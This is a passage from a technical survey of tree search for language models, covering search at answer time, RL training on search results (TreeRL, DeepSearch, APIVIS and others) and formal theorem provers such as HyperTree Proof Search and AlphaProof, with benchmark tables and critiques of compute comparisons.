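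Wang and colleagues also compare the search with single answers from larger models. With a budget of 64, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 61.0 percent, nearly the same as the 60.8 percent that DeepSeek-R1 scored with a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By their formula, the smaller model's 64 answers took about 24 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1's one.

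### When a larger budget makes search worse

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search can outperform repeated sampling at first but then fall behind. They tested the 7-billion-parameter models Mistral and DeepSeekMath on GSM8K and MATH. Their beam search generated eight candidate continuations of each partial solution it kept, then selected among them using a learned scorer (the "verifier"), which was either a value model or a PRM.

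They measured *coverage*, the share of problems where at least one finished answer is right. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the beam search gained or lost on MATH compared with the same number of separate answers, using DeepSeekMath and a value model. MATH has five levels of difficulty, and for the last row Yu and colleagues trained the policy and the value model only on levels 1 to 4.

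| Problems | 1 finished answer | 32 finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search would do even worse in a comparison at equal computation. It writes about eight times as much text per finished answer as sampling answers separately, so part of its early lead comes from extra computation. By the time it finishes 32 answers, it has written about as much text as 256 separate answers, yet it covers fewer problems than 32 separate answers do.

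Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by completing the partial solutions that the search had considered. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with a value model, the policy had generated candidates that could still lead to the right answer, but the search had dropped all of them. On MATH, they counted a candidate as viable if at least one of 16 completions succeeded, so some of the dropped candidates were probably poor.

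The bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores may add to the problem. Yu and colleagues tried drawing the surviving candidates at random, only slightly favoring those with higher scores. On MATH, choosing eight of 64 candidates this way kept a viable one 6.1 percentage points more often than taking the top eight. The difference was 11.2 points on problems from a level missing from training.

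More varied answers tend to raise coverage, but beam search reduces variety by continuing only a few openings. Coverage is the right measure when a verifier can check every answer, as with formal proofs. If the program must return a single answer without checking, lower coverage may be acceptable as long as a larger share of the answers are right. The results of Yu and colleagues are therefore compatible with the higher accuracy that Wang and colleagues found.

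Ugadiarov and colleagues found that the accuracy of the chosen answer can also fall. They ran an AlphaZero-style search like TS-LLM's with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which they first trained on each task. The tasks were GSM8K and Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They compared this search with their own method, ReSCALE, which replaces PUCT and the random noise at the root with Gumbel search but keeps the same policy and value networks.

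| Budget | GSM8K tokens | AlphaZero-style | ReSCALE | Game24 tokens | AlphaZero-style | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Each accuracy is an average over several settings for the width, the depth and the number of simulations. The AlphaZero-style search's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.1 percentage points from the medium to the large budget, well beyond the variation between settings. Its drop of 1.4 points on Game24 is less certain.

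Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, in the trees behind wrong answers, the AlphaZero-style search put most of its simulations into a few sentences. The imbalance grew with larger budgets. The program then chose the most visited sentence, even if a less visited one might have been better. Shared errors, like those behind KataGo's blind spot, may be part of the cause. If the value network fails to detect a mistake in a sentence, it may also fail to detect it in every continuation.

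In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE reached 60.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving, which divides the simulations among candidates and discards the weaker ones in rounds, and by 1.7 points without the Gumbel noise. Sequential halving therefore seems to matter most.

The gain from a larger budget was still small. With its best settings, the AlphaZero-style search reached 58.8 percent on GSM8K using at most 2,000 tokens, and ReSCALE reached 59.7 percent using 16,000 or more. ReSCALE did best at the medium budget, reaching 60.2 percent.

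Ugadiarov and colleagues also tested best-of-32 with the same value network. Best-of-32 scored 53.4 percent on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens and 54.1 percent on Game24 with 2,500. Both searches scored 2 to 3 points higher on GSM8K and 17 to 20 points higher on Game24, with fewer tokens. But the policy could have written about 150 separate answers within the large GSM8K budget, and they did not test best-of-N at that size or majority voting at any size.

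### Many simulations at once

Best-of-N can generate all its answers at the same time, but a tree search needs a way to keep parallel simulations from following the same path. AlphaGo used virtual losses for this. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness instead. In each round, multiple simulations, called particles, choose their moves independently. The search computes the move probabilities with the same formula as Gumbel search's training target, then makes the choices slightly more random so that fewer particles take the same path. It corrects for this change when it averages the results. When two particles reach the same leaf, it counts the network's evaluation only once, because a second copy adds no information.

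Most of the tests used board games and simulated robots, but one used a language model as an agent in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, received the board as text. For each position in the tree, the program sampled eight replies from the model and used the share that named each move as that move's prior. It estimated the position's value by averaging the results of eight rollouts of random moves under the true rules, instead of using a value network.

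Oren and colleagues tested the method on 200 one-box puzzles, using eight rounds of search per move and between 1 and 32 particles. They report that it improved with more particles and compared well with two versions of the older approach. The experiment compared only tree searches, so it doesn't show whether the method beats best-of-N. With 32 particles, a single move can require up to 2,048 replies from the language model. To check that the puzzles were solvable, Oren and colleagues used ordinary exhaustive search, which solves all 200 without a language model.

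In AlphaZero-style training on Go, the method with four particles learned from fewer positions than Gumbel search, but it evaluated four times as many paths in each position. When it generated only a quarter as many training positions, to make the total computation roughly equal, the two methods performed about the same. The method's main advantage is therefore speed on hardware that can evaluate many positions at once.

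### Where search has helped

Search helped most when the scorer suited the policy. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on the small DeepSeek model with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs that other researchers had trained on shorter solutions. With either PRM, adding search to the weighted vote raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points with the team's own, smaller value model. A scorer trained on the team's data to compare finished answers raised it by 1.7 points, so suitable training text may matter more than labels for individual steps. A value model also goes out of date when a developer improves or replaces the policy.

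Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 fell when they used blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens. Smaller blocks give the search more chances to correct the policy, but also more chances to drop a good answer because of a wrong score. Keeping the better of two continuations also worked better than choosing among larger groups.

How much search helps depends on the task. In Game24, one bad step can make the problem impossible. The numbers 2, 5, 6 and 7 have a solution, 6 × (7 − 5) × 2 = 24, but a model that starts with 6 × 7 = 42 can't reach 24 with the numbers that remain. Best-of-N would finish this attempt anyway, while a search can stop and use its tokens on other branches. This probably explains much of the search's lead of 17 points or more on Game24. In a mathematics problem, a reasoning model can correct a wrong step later, so dropping the step early saves less.

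Choosing better among finished answers could help more than search does. On Wang and colleagues' 120 competition problems, the small DeepSeek model solved 63.9 percent at least once in 256 attempts. Value-guided search with the same budget returned a correct answer for 45.7 percent. With a verifier that could recognize correct answers without an answer key, plain repeated sampling would have scored about 18 percentage points higher than the search.

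## Training language models on what search finds

A program that searches at answer time must search again for every question. AlphaZero also trained its policy on the search results, which made the policy stronger even without search. This idea works for a language model if the trained model, answering without search, beats a model trained on ordinary samples with the same total compute. The totals must match because the compute used for search could instead have been used to sample more answers or train for longer.

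### Rounds of search and fine-tuning

The first attempts ran search and training in separate phases. In each round, the current model searched for solutions to problems with known answers, researchers filtered the results, and fine-tuning on the remaining solutions produced the next round's model. AlphaMath ran three such rounds. ReST-MCTS* (2024) used a process reward model to guide the search. Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced imitation with preference learning, which takes a better and a worse continuation and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. rStar-Math, a Microsoft system from January 2025, ran four rounds. Its main reported scores also relied on search at answer time, so they don't show how much the policy alone had learned.

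Such *offline* rounds can improve a model much less than RLVR does. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compares two rounds of preference learning with two rounds of GRPO, using the same problems to train several models to write programs. The preference learning method sampled whole programs instead of searching a tree, so the comparison tests offline training, not search. The table gives average percentage scores on programming benchmarks.

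| Model | Start | Offline, round 1 | Offline, round 2 | GRPO, round 1 | GRPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 51.2 |

The second offline round changed the average by at most 0.3 points in either direction. One likely reason is that all the training text in a round comes from the model as it was at the start of the round, so the model keeps learning from that text even after updates have changed how it would write. RLVR instead samples new answers from the current model throughout training. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists two weaknesses of offline search, the mismatch between the training text and the current model and the tendency to exploit a reward model's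 errors, and cites DeepSeek's experience with R1 for both.

### Step-level credit from a tree

Hou and colleagues therefore used tree search within RLVR itself. Their method, TreeRL, first writes six complete answers to a problem. In each answer, it finds the two tokens the model gave the lowest probability, ignoring the last part of the answer, and writes two new endings from each of them. This produces 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 answers for about as much generated text as 16 separate ones, because the branches share their beginnings. Hou and colleagues had also tried standard MCTS, but with the same amount of generated text it found a right answer to fewer problems than separate sampling did. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* also shares beginnings between attempts, but for models that act in several turns, which fits more attempts into a fixed number of tokens or tool calls.

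The tree also helps to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit. In GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. TreeRL treats the text between two branching points as a step, and estimates the step's value V(s) as the share of right answers among the n(s) finished answers that contain it. The credit for the step is

R(s) = [(V(s) − V(root)) + (V(s) − V(parent))] / √n(s)

where V(root) is the share of right answers among all those written for the problem, and the parent is the step before. For example, suppose that four of eight answers are right, so V(root) is 0.5. Four of the eight begin with step A, and three of these are right. After A, two answers continue with step B and two with step C.

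| Step | Right answers | V(s) | V(s) − V(root) | V(s) − V(parent) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.18 |

With the same eight answers, GRPO would give C an advantage of +1 in the right answer and −1 in the wrong one, so the two would cancel. TreeRL makes C less likely, because after A the model usually does better than one right answer in two.

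Like VinePPO, TreeRL estimates values from completions and needs no critic, but it has very few completions for each step. Each of its trees contains five finished answers, so the value of a shared step comes from three or five of them. If the true success rate is 50 percent, an estimate from three answers has a standard error of 0.29.

Hou and colleagues trained three models both with TreeRL and with separate answers, then tested them without search on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The table shows average accuracy.

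| Model | Before RLVR | Separate answers | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

The two methods generated similar amounts of text, but TreeRL trained on 480 answers per update and the other method on 256. Some of TreeRL's lead of 1.3 to 2.9 points may therefore come from the extra training computation.

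### Weighting the branches

When several answers branch from a shared step, TreeRL stores that step once for each answer. Dividing by √n(s), where n(s) is the number of answers containing the step, only partly corrects for the repetition. A step shared by four answers still counts twice as much in training as it would in a single answer.

In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) derived weights that remove the distortion. Their method stores each piece of text once. If a beginning has three endings, each ending gets a weight of 1/3, and if one of these endings then splits in two, each part gets 1/6. With these weights, the average training gradient is the same as for separate answers, as long as the program decides where to branch before it sees what follows. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the relative error of the unweighted gradient grew from 0.125 without branching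 to 0.488 with 15 additional endings. With the weights, it stayed between 0.122 and 0.126.

However, a search is useful because it can use earlier results to choose where to continue. Lu and colleagues' search, OPTS, looks for the point where the critic's estimate exceeds the actual result by the most. If the critic gave a partial answer a 0.8 chance of success and the answer turned out wrong, the program may go back to that point and have the current policy write a new ending. Using results to choose that point breaks the condition on the weights. Lu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting bias but could not eliminate it.

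Lu and colleagues also deliberately introduced a bias. For text, the program scores a shared beginning by its best ending rather than the average of its endings. If three endings fail and one succeeds, training makes the beginning more likely, even though the model usually fails from there. This can lead the model back to beginnings from which success is possible before it can succeed reliably. In environments with random events, where the best result may just be lucky, they use the average.

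A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems when the verifier's results determined where the search branched than when the model wrote each answer separately. In eight attempts per problem, it solved 75.6 percent of 902 problems at least once with the search and 73.0 percent without it. With 128 attempts, the figures were 82.6 and 80.8 percent.

For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained four models for 400 steps, with 4,096 rollouts per step for every method. They then sampled 32 answers to each of the 902 problems without search. The table shows the share of correct answers. DAPO is a strong method without a critic.

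| Model | PPO | DAPO | OPTS-TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.13% | 49.53% | 50.85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.87% | 59.08% | 61.19% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.11% | 60.51% | 64.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.86% | 68.88% | 68.82% |

PPO is the closest comparison because it also uses a critic, and OPTS-TTPO beat it by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On the strongest model, OPTS-TTPO was level with DAPO. It beat every other method by 0.4 to 2.3 points on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 answers. These budgets count rollouts, so the methods may have taken different amounts of time.

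Branching at random points raised the scores of five simulated robots late in training by an average of 5.3 percent over PPO, and choosing the points by search raised them by 8.0 percent. Also crediting the best ending increased the gain to 11.5 percent without the branch weights and 18.7 percent with them.

### DeepSearch at equal GPU-hours

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared search with ordinary training at nearly equal computing time. The starting model was Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a small model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of RLVR and was improving only slowly.

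DeepSearch concentrates on problems that the model fails in all four attempts. GRPO would usually provide no training signal from such a group of attempts. For these problems, the model builds a tree of reasoning steps, writing several candidates at a time until some answers are complete and the verifier can mark them. The program chooses where to continue by comparing all the unexpanded steps in the tree, instead of working down from the root. It uses no value network and prefers steps whose parents have led to good results, with a small bonus for depth. On very hard problems, one tree took about 18 minutes.

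When the search finds a correct answer, every step on the path gets positive credit, and later steps get more. In a path of 20 steps, the fifth gets a quarter as much credit as the last. If all the new answers are wrong, the program picks the one the model was most confident in and trains the model against it. It also stores correct answers so that it doesn't have to search the same problem again.

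The table compares DeepSearch with longer ordinary training of the same model. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, without search.

| Additional training | Steps | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a penalty for changing the policy | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO with a penalty for changing the policy | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
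| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

At about 330 GPU-hours, DeepSearch led by 1.17 points, although each of its steps took more than six times as long. Its accuracy improved most over the starting model on AIME 2025, by 2.5 points, and rose by only 0.3 points on the easier MATH problems. Wu and colleagues also claim that DeepSearch was 72 times as efficient as the training of the Nemotron model, which took 24,000 GPU-hours. This comparison is misleading because DeepSearch started from the finished Nemotron model and so also depended on those 24,000 hours.

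Adding tree search did not improve accuracy by itself. Wu and colleagues' first version, which used a simple rule to assign credit, lowered the model's accuracy from 61.70 to 60.27 percent. Better credit rules raised it to 62.32 percent, and comparing all unexpanded steps raised it to 62.95 percent.

The choice of wrong answers mattered about as much. When the program trained against a random wrong answer instead of the most confident one, accuracy was 62.09 percent, almost the same as after 785 steps of ordinary training. Much of DeepSearch's advantage depends on learning from confident mistakes. A program could also look for such mistakes among ordinary samples, without building a tree.

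### Restarting from good partial answers

Zhoubian and colleagues' own method, ReST-GRPO, returns to promising positions, as tree search does, but without building a tree. Before each round of training, the model writes several programs for every problem. The method drops problems on which all the programs score about the same, because the model would learn little from them with GRPO. If the best program for a remaining problem scores high enough, the method uses its lines up to some cutoff as an additional starting point for GRPO.

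The model then writes new endings and learns from their results, but doesn't learn to imitate the stored beginning. The probability of cutting at a given line falls by a constant factor with each line, so most beginnings are short and leave much of the program to write.

After two rounds, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.5 percent without search, compared with 59.0 for GRPO and 59.7 for DAPO. About 4 of the 6.5 points over GRPO come from one benchmark, APPS-500, where it scored 56.5 percent and GRPO scored 40.3. On the other three models in the earlier table, the lead over GRPO was between 1.9 and 4.4 points.

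In a shorter run with 2,000 updates, Zhoubian and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately and together. GRPO alone scored 18.0 percent on APPS-500. Dropping uninformative problems and restarting from good partial programs helped about equally, raising the score to 19.3 and 19.0 percent respectively. Doing both raised it to 20.7 percent.

The method also needed less computation than GRPO. With Llama-3-8B, 10,000 training steps took 1,752 GPU-hours, including the initial sampling, compared with 2,080 for GRPO. The average benchmark score rose by 12.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for GRPO. The method probably saves time because the model starts from partial programs and only has to write the rest.

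After training the policy, Zhoubian and colleagues use tree search to train a value model for it and then to generate answers. On APPS-500, the GRPO policy scored 53.8 percent with tree search and its own value model, while the ReST-GRPO policy scored 56.5 percent without search and 64.2 percent with it. Choosing the best of 260 complete programs with the same value model took about as long as the tree search and scored 61.9 percent.

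### Gumbel search inside GRPO

Lu and colleagues proved that the answers OPTS finds are on average at least as good as the policy's own, but their proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Gumbel search to provide a similar guarantee, which also limits how much worse the answers can be when the estimates are wrong. Its system, APIVIS, divides an answer into chunks, which usually end at a blank line.

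For each problem, the model writes three answers without search and three with it. In each answer written with search, it pauses at up to ten chunk boundaries. Each time, it proposes four possible next chunks, and a Gumbel search with eight simulations chooses among them. Each simulation follows the least visited branch to a leaf, where a value model estimates the chance of success. The program keeps the chosen chunk and its best continuation and discards the other branches, and the model continues writing from there.

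GRPO compares all six answers, three ordinary and three from search. Suppose only one of the six is right, and it came from search. Training on the three ordinary answers alone would have taught the model nothing, but training on all six makes the right answer more likely.

If all six are wrong, GRPO still has nothing to learn from. APIVIS therefore adds a second loss:

loss = GRPO loss − 0.1 · (average log-probability of the tokens in improved chunks)

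A chunk counts as improved if its value after the search is more than 0.001 higher than the value before the search or the value of the chunk the policy would have written directly. It can count as improved even in a wrong answer. In a check of 64 groups late in the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 31 groups had no right answer, and about a quarter of the answers in these groups contained improved chunks. The verifier rejected all of these answers, so the model learns from them only to write what the value model scores highly. The threshold is so low that a small error in the value estimate can make a chunk count as improved.

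### The guarantee and its limit

The theorem behind APIVIS adapts the policy improvement argument to actions that are too numerous to list. Suppose the model proposes C chunks whose true chances of leading to a right answer are q_1 to q_C. The search chooses chunk i with probability

ρ(i) = exp(h(q_i)) / Σ_j exp(h(q_j))

where h is any function that never decreases. The chosen chunk is then at least as good on average as a random one of the C candidates. The candidates are samples from the policy, so a random candidate is, on average, exactly as good as the policy's own next chunk. Choosing by value can therefore only help, even though the search has seen just four of the countless chunks the model might have written.

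For example, if the four candidates have success rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a random choice succeeds 35 percent of the time. With h(q) = 5q, the search raises this to 49 percent. But if the value model swaps the values of the best candidate and one of the worst, the success rate falls to 28 percent.

Liu and colleagues also prove how much such errors can cost. If no estimate is off by more than ε, one choice can lose at most 2ε compared with the policy. One ε is for a chosen chunk that is worse than it looks, and the other is for alternatives that are better than they look. With up to K searched states in an answer, the total loss is at most 2Kε:

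V(with search) ≥ V(policy) − 2Kε

With K = 10, an error of 0.02 at each choice could therefore lower the success rate by as much as 40 percentage points. The larger model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, with 4 billion parameters, got 29.7 percent of its ordinary training answers right. For this model, the bound rules out a fall to zero only if every value estimate is within about 0.015 of the true value, and value models for text have been far less accurate than that. The theorem also covers only the answers written with search, so it doesn't guarantee that training on them improves the model.

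### What APIVIS gained

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps with each method and tested each resulting model on four sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem without search. The comparison includes LATR, which branches during sampling to make answers more varied, and TS-LLM, the AlphaZero-style search from 2024. All runs used eight GPUs.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Training hours |
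|---|---|---|
| None | 18.97% | – |
| GRPO | 36.82% | 6.3 |
| LATR | 36.54% | 38.6 |
| TS-LLM | 36.15% | 40.2 |
| APIVIS with standard MCTS, no second loss | 36.29% | 18.2 |
| APIVIS without the second loss | 39.32% | 19.2 |
| APIVIS | 40.02% | 20.1 |
| APIVIS, searching only at uncertain points | 39.98% | 12.3 |

APIVIS beat GRPO by 3.2 points on average and led on all four benchmarks. Gumbel search accounted for 2.5 of these points, and the second loss added the other 0.7. The other kinds of search took three to six times as long as GRPO and produced slightly weaker models. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, APIVIS reached 27.79 percent, compared with 25.26 for GRPO and 25.10 for standard MCTS.

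Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computing time. In the 20 hours that APIVIS needed, GRPO could have trained for about 317 steps instead of 100. The additional steps might have added little, because most of the improvement in all the 4-billion-parameter runs came within the first 20 to 40 steps.

They also trained each version only once, so chance could have affected any single result. The overall pattern is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained the larger model six times with Gumbel search, including runs with other search settings, and its accuracy was always between 39.2 and 40.1 percent. The four runs with GRPO, LATR, TS-LLM and standard MCTS all scored between 36.1 and 36.9 percent. Differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, although all the runs used the same data in the same order.

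Allowing more search did not help much. When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of searched chunks per answer from 5 to 10 and then 20, accuracy went from 39.20 percent to 40.02 and then 39.84. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 answers was highest with the limit of 5, at 62.8 percent, compared with 60.3 percent at 10 and 61.0 percent at 20.

### A weak value model

The value model had 1.5 billion parameters and stayed fixed throughout training. Liu and colleagues took it from Wang and colleagues' work on value-guided search, where it had learned from long answers to predict whether a small DeepSeek reasoning model would succeed. APIVIS used it to score short chunks written by a different model, which kept changing during training.

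Liu and colleagues tested how well it ranked candidate chunks on 35 validation problems. Near the end of the smaller model's training, the rank correlation between its scores and the candidates' success was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Its top choice succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often than the average candidate. For the larger model, the correlation was 0.15, which could be due to chance, and the top choice was no better than average.

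During training, however, search did produce better answers. The larger model's searched answers were right 35.1 percent of the time, compared with 29.7 percent for its ordinary ones. Within each group, the searched half did better than the ordinary half on 25 percent of the problems, worse on 14 percent, and equally well on the rest. The training figures are averages over all 100 steps, while the ranking test used only the final model, so the value model may have been useful at first and then become outdated. The ranking test was also small enough to miss a modest benefit.

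The last row of the results table is harder to explain. The version in that row searched only where the next token was uncertain and the estimated chance of success, V, was not close to 0 or 1. It measured the second condition by 4V(1 − V), which is 1 when V is 0.5 and 0.36 when V is 0.9. The searched answers averaged 0.52 searched chunks, compared with 3.91 in the standard version, so at least 48 percent of them contained none. Accuracy was still about 3 points higher than with GRPO, for roughly twice the training time. Either a few well-placed searches are enough, or something else in the training contributed to the gain. This version also differs from the standard one in not applying the second loss to wrong answers.

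### A small Countdown experiment

Ayush Tambde's individual project, *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, which he announced online as at2005 (2026), followed AlphaZero more closely. He used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines four whole numbers to reach a target. The figures here come from *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of his post.

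The model marked each reasoning step with tags, and the program treated a step as one move. It used PUCT to search, with a value head on the language model, and several simulations ran in parallel with virtual losses to keep them apart. PPO then trained the model on the reasoning paths the search had found. Rewarding only exact solutions made training unstable, so Tambde rewarded answers for being close:

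reward = 1 − 2 · min(|t − p| / t, 1)

where t is the target and p is the model's result. With a target of 50, a result of 45 earns 0.8, although the model may be no nearer to finding the exact combination.

In the tests, only exact answers counted and the model did not search. Of its answers, 11.3 percent were correct, up from 3.1 percent before training. CISPO, an RLVR algorithm without search, reached 8.4 percent, and best-of-N reached 7.7 percent. Tambde acknowledged that MCTS used more computation than GRPO to produce each training example, so the 2.9-point lead over CISPO was not achieved with equal computation.

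He had first tried GSM8K and found hardly any difference between MCTS and GRPO. Countdown is more like Game24, where search at answer time had also improved results more than it did on GSM8K.

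## Formal proofs and board games played by language models

In Countdown, a program can check every step because the rules of arithmetic are exact. Formal proofs make the same kind of checking possible in much of mathematics. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

### Goals and tactics

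In a Lean proof, the state is the set of open goals, each with the facts available for proving it. An action is a *tactic*, a command that solves a goal or replaces it with new ones. Suppose the goal is to show that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers. A tactic can start an induction on k, which replaces the goal with two new ones, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

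Many earlier provers used best-first search, which has no value estimate. As *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes it, the program always extends the state whose tactics so far have the highest combined probability. A state reached by three tactics, each with a probability of 50 percent, scores 12.5 percent, so the program extends it before a state reached by one tactic with a probability of 10 percent. The program may therefore take a long time to follow up an unusual first step, even if that step makes the rest of the proof easy.

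Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, explain why AlphaZero's search can't be applied directly to theorem proving. As with reasoning steps, the program has to sample tactics from a language model instead of listing them all. A bad tactic can also leave a goal that is impossible to prove, and the search may waste much of its budget on that goal. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the program has to prove all of them.

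The search tree therefore has OR nodes, where the program needs one tactic that works, and AND nodes, where it must prove every goal. The search resembles a game in which the prover chooses a tactic and an opponent replies with the hardest remaining goal.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the forerunner of today's tree-search provers. Each simulation chooses a tactic for a goal and then follows every goal the tactic creates, so it ends at several leaves instead of one. A critic estimates the chance of proving each leaf, and the program multiplies these estimates as it works back up the tree. If a tactic leaves three goals with estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its value is 0.36. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the chance of proving one goal doesn't depend on whether the others are proved.

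The system trained on proofs it found. On miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems in Lean, it proved 41.0 percent of the test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 36.6 percent for the best earlier system.

Lample and colleagues also tried a training target like AlphaZero's, using the tactics that the search favored in every well-visited state. In Metamath, a simpler proof language, this model proved 51.6 percent of the validation theorems within eight attempts, while a model trained only on the shortest proof found for each theorem proved 68.6 percent. Both models had attempted these theorems during training. On new theorems, the gap was smaller, with scores of 54.4 and 57.4 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that a search can visit a tactic many times without it leading to a proof, whereas every tactic in a finished proof contributed to it.

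The critic was useful too. Without it, the success rate on new Metamath theorems fell from 57.4 to 52.2 percent.

### AlphaProof's search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. Its network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. One part reads the current goals, a second writes tactics, and a third estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

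Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher values. When a goal splits, AlphaProof uses the lowest value among the parts instead of their sum. Parts that need 3, 5 and 10 more tactics therefore have a combined value of −10, not −18. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. For example, splitting a goal into two parts of 9 tactics each gives a higher value (−9) than splitting it into parts of 3 and 15 (−15).

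The search uses PUCT, with a goal's estimated number of remaining tactics, n, converted into

Q = 0.99^(n − 1)

This gives 1 for a goal that needs one more tactic, about 0.90 for eleven and 0.37 for 101. To choose among the parts of a split goal, the program uses 1 − Q instead, so it works on the hardest part first. If that part can't be proved, the program has done little work on the others.

At a new leaf, AlphaProof samples six tactics, discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. It samples six more if

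number of earlier samplings ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

where N is the number of visits to the state. With these settings, the second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. The program can therefore find a tactic that was missing from its first sample, but only in states that the search keeps returning to.

The settings that Hubert and colleagues chose also give the priors little influence. The search raises each tactic's probability to the power 1/200, so if one tactic is 100 times as likely as another, its prior is only 2.3 percent higher. The policy affects the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree, and the choice among them depends mostly on the value estimates.

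AlphaZero picks a move and then searches again from the new position. AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt because it can freely return to any earlier state.

### Training on 80 million statements

A prover needs a supply of theorems to train on, whereas a Go program can always start from the empty board. DeepMind had a version of its language model Gemini translate about 1 million problems into Lean multiple times each, which produced about 80 million statements. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, experts judged 60 percent of the translations correct. AlphaProof can still train on a wrong translation, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

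The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 human-written tactics from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. In the main training loop, a scheduler selected statements and assigned AlphaProof half to prove and half to disprove. It prioritized new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. The first attempt had a budget of 250 simulations, and the scheduler increased this by 17 percent for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

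AlphaProof trained on the proofs and disproofs it found. The policy learned to write the tactics in them, and the value head learned to predict how many steps were left. AlphaProof discarded failed attempts, whereas AlphaZero trained on both sides of every game and so learned from losses too. A failed attempt doesn't show that a statement is false, since the search may have run out of time. But discarding these attempts left the value head with no examples of goals that AlphaProof failed to prove, which probably made dead ends harder to recognize.

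This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day. Translating the problems took another 100,000. The training made search more efficient. The final network solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while early versions solved fewer even with far more search.

### Learning during the attempt

When search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof runs the usual training loop on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or exhausts its budget.

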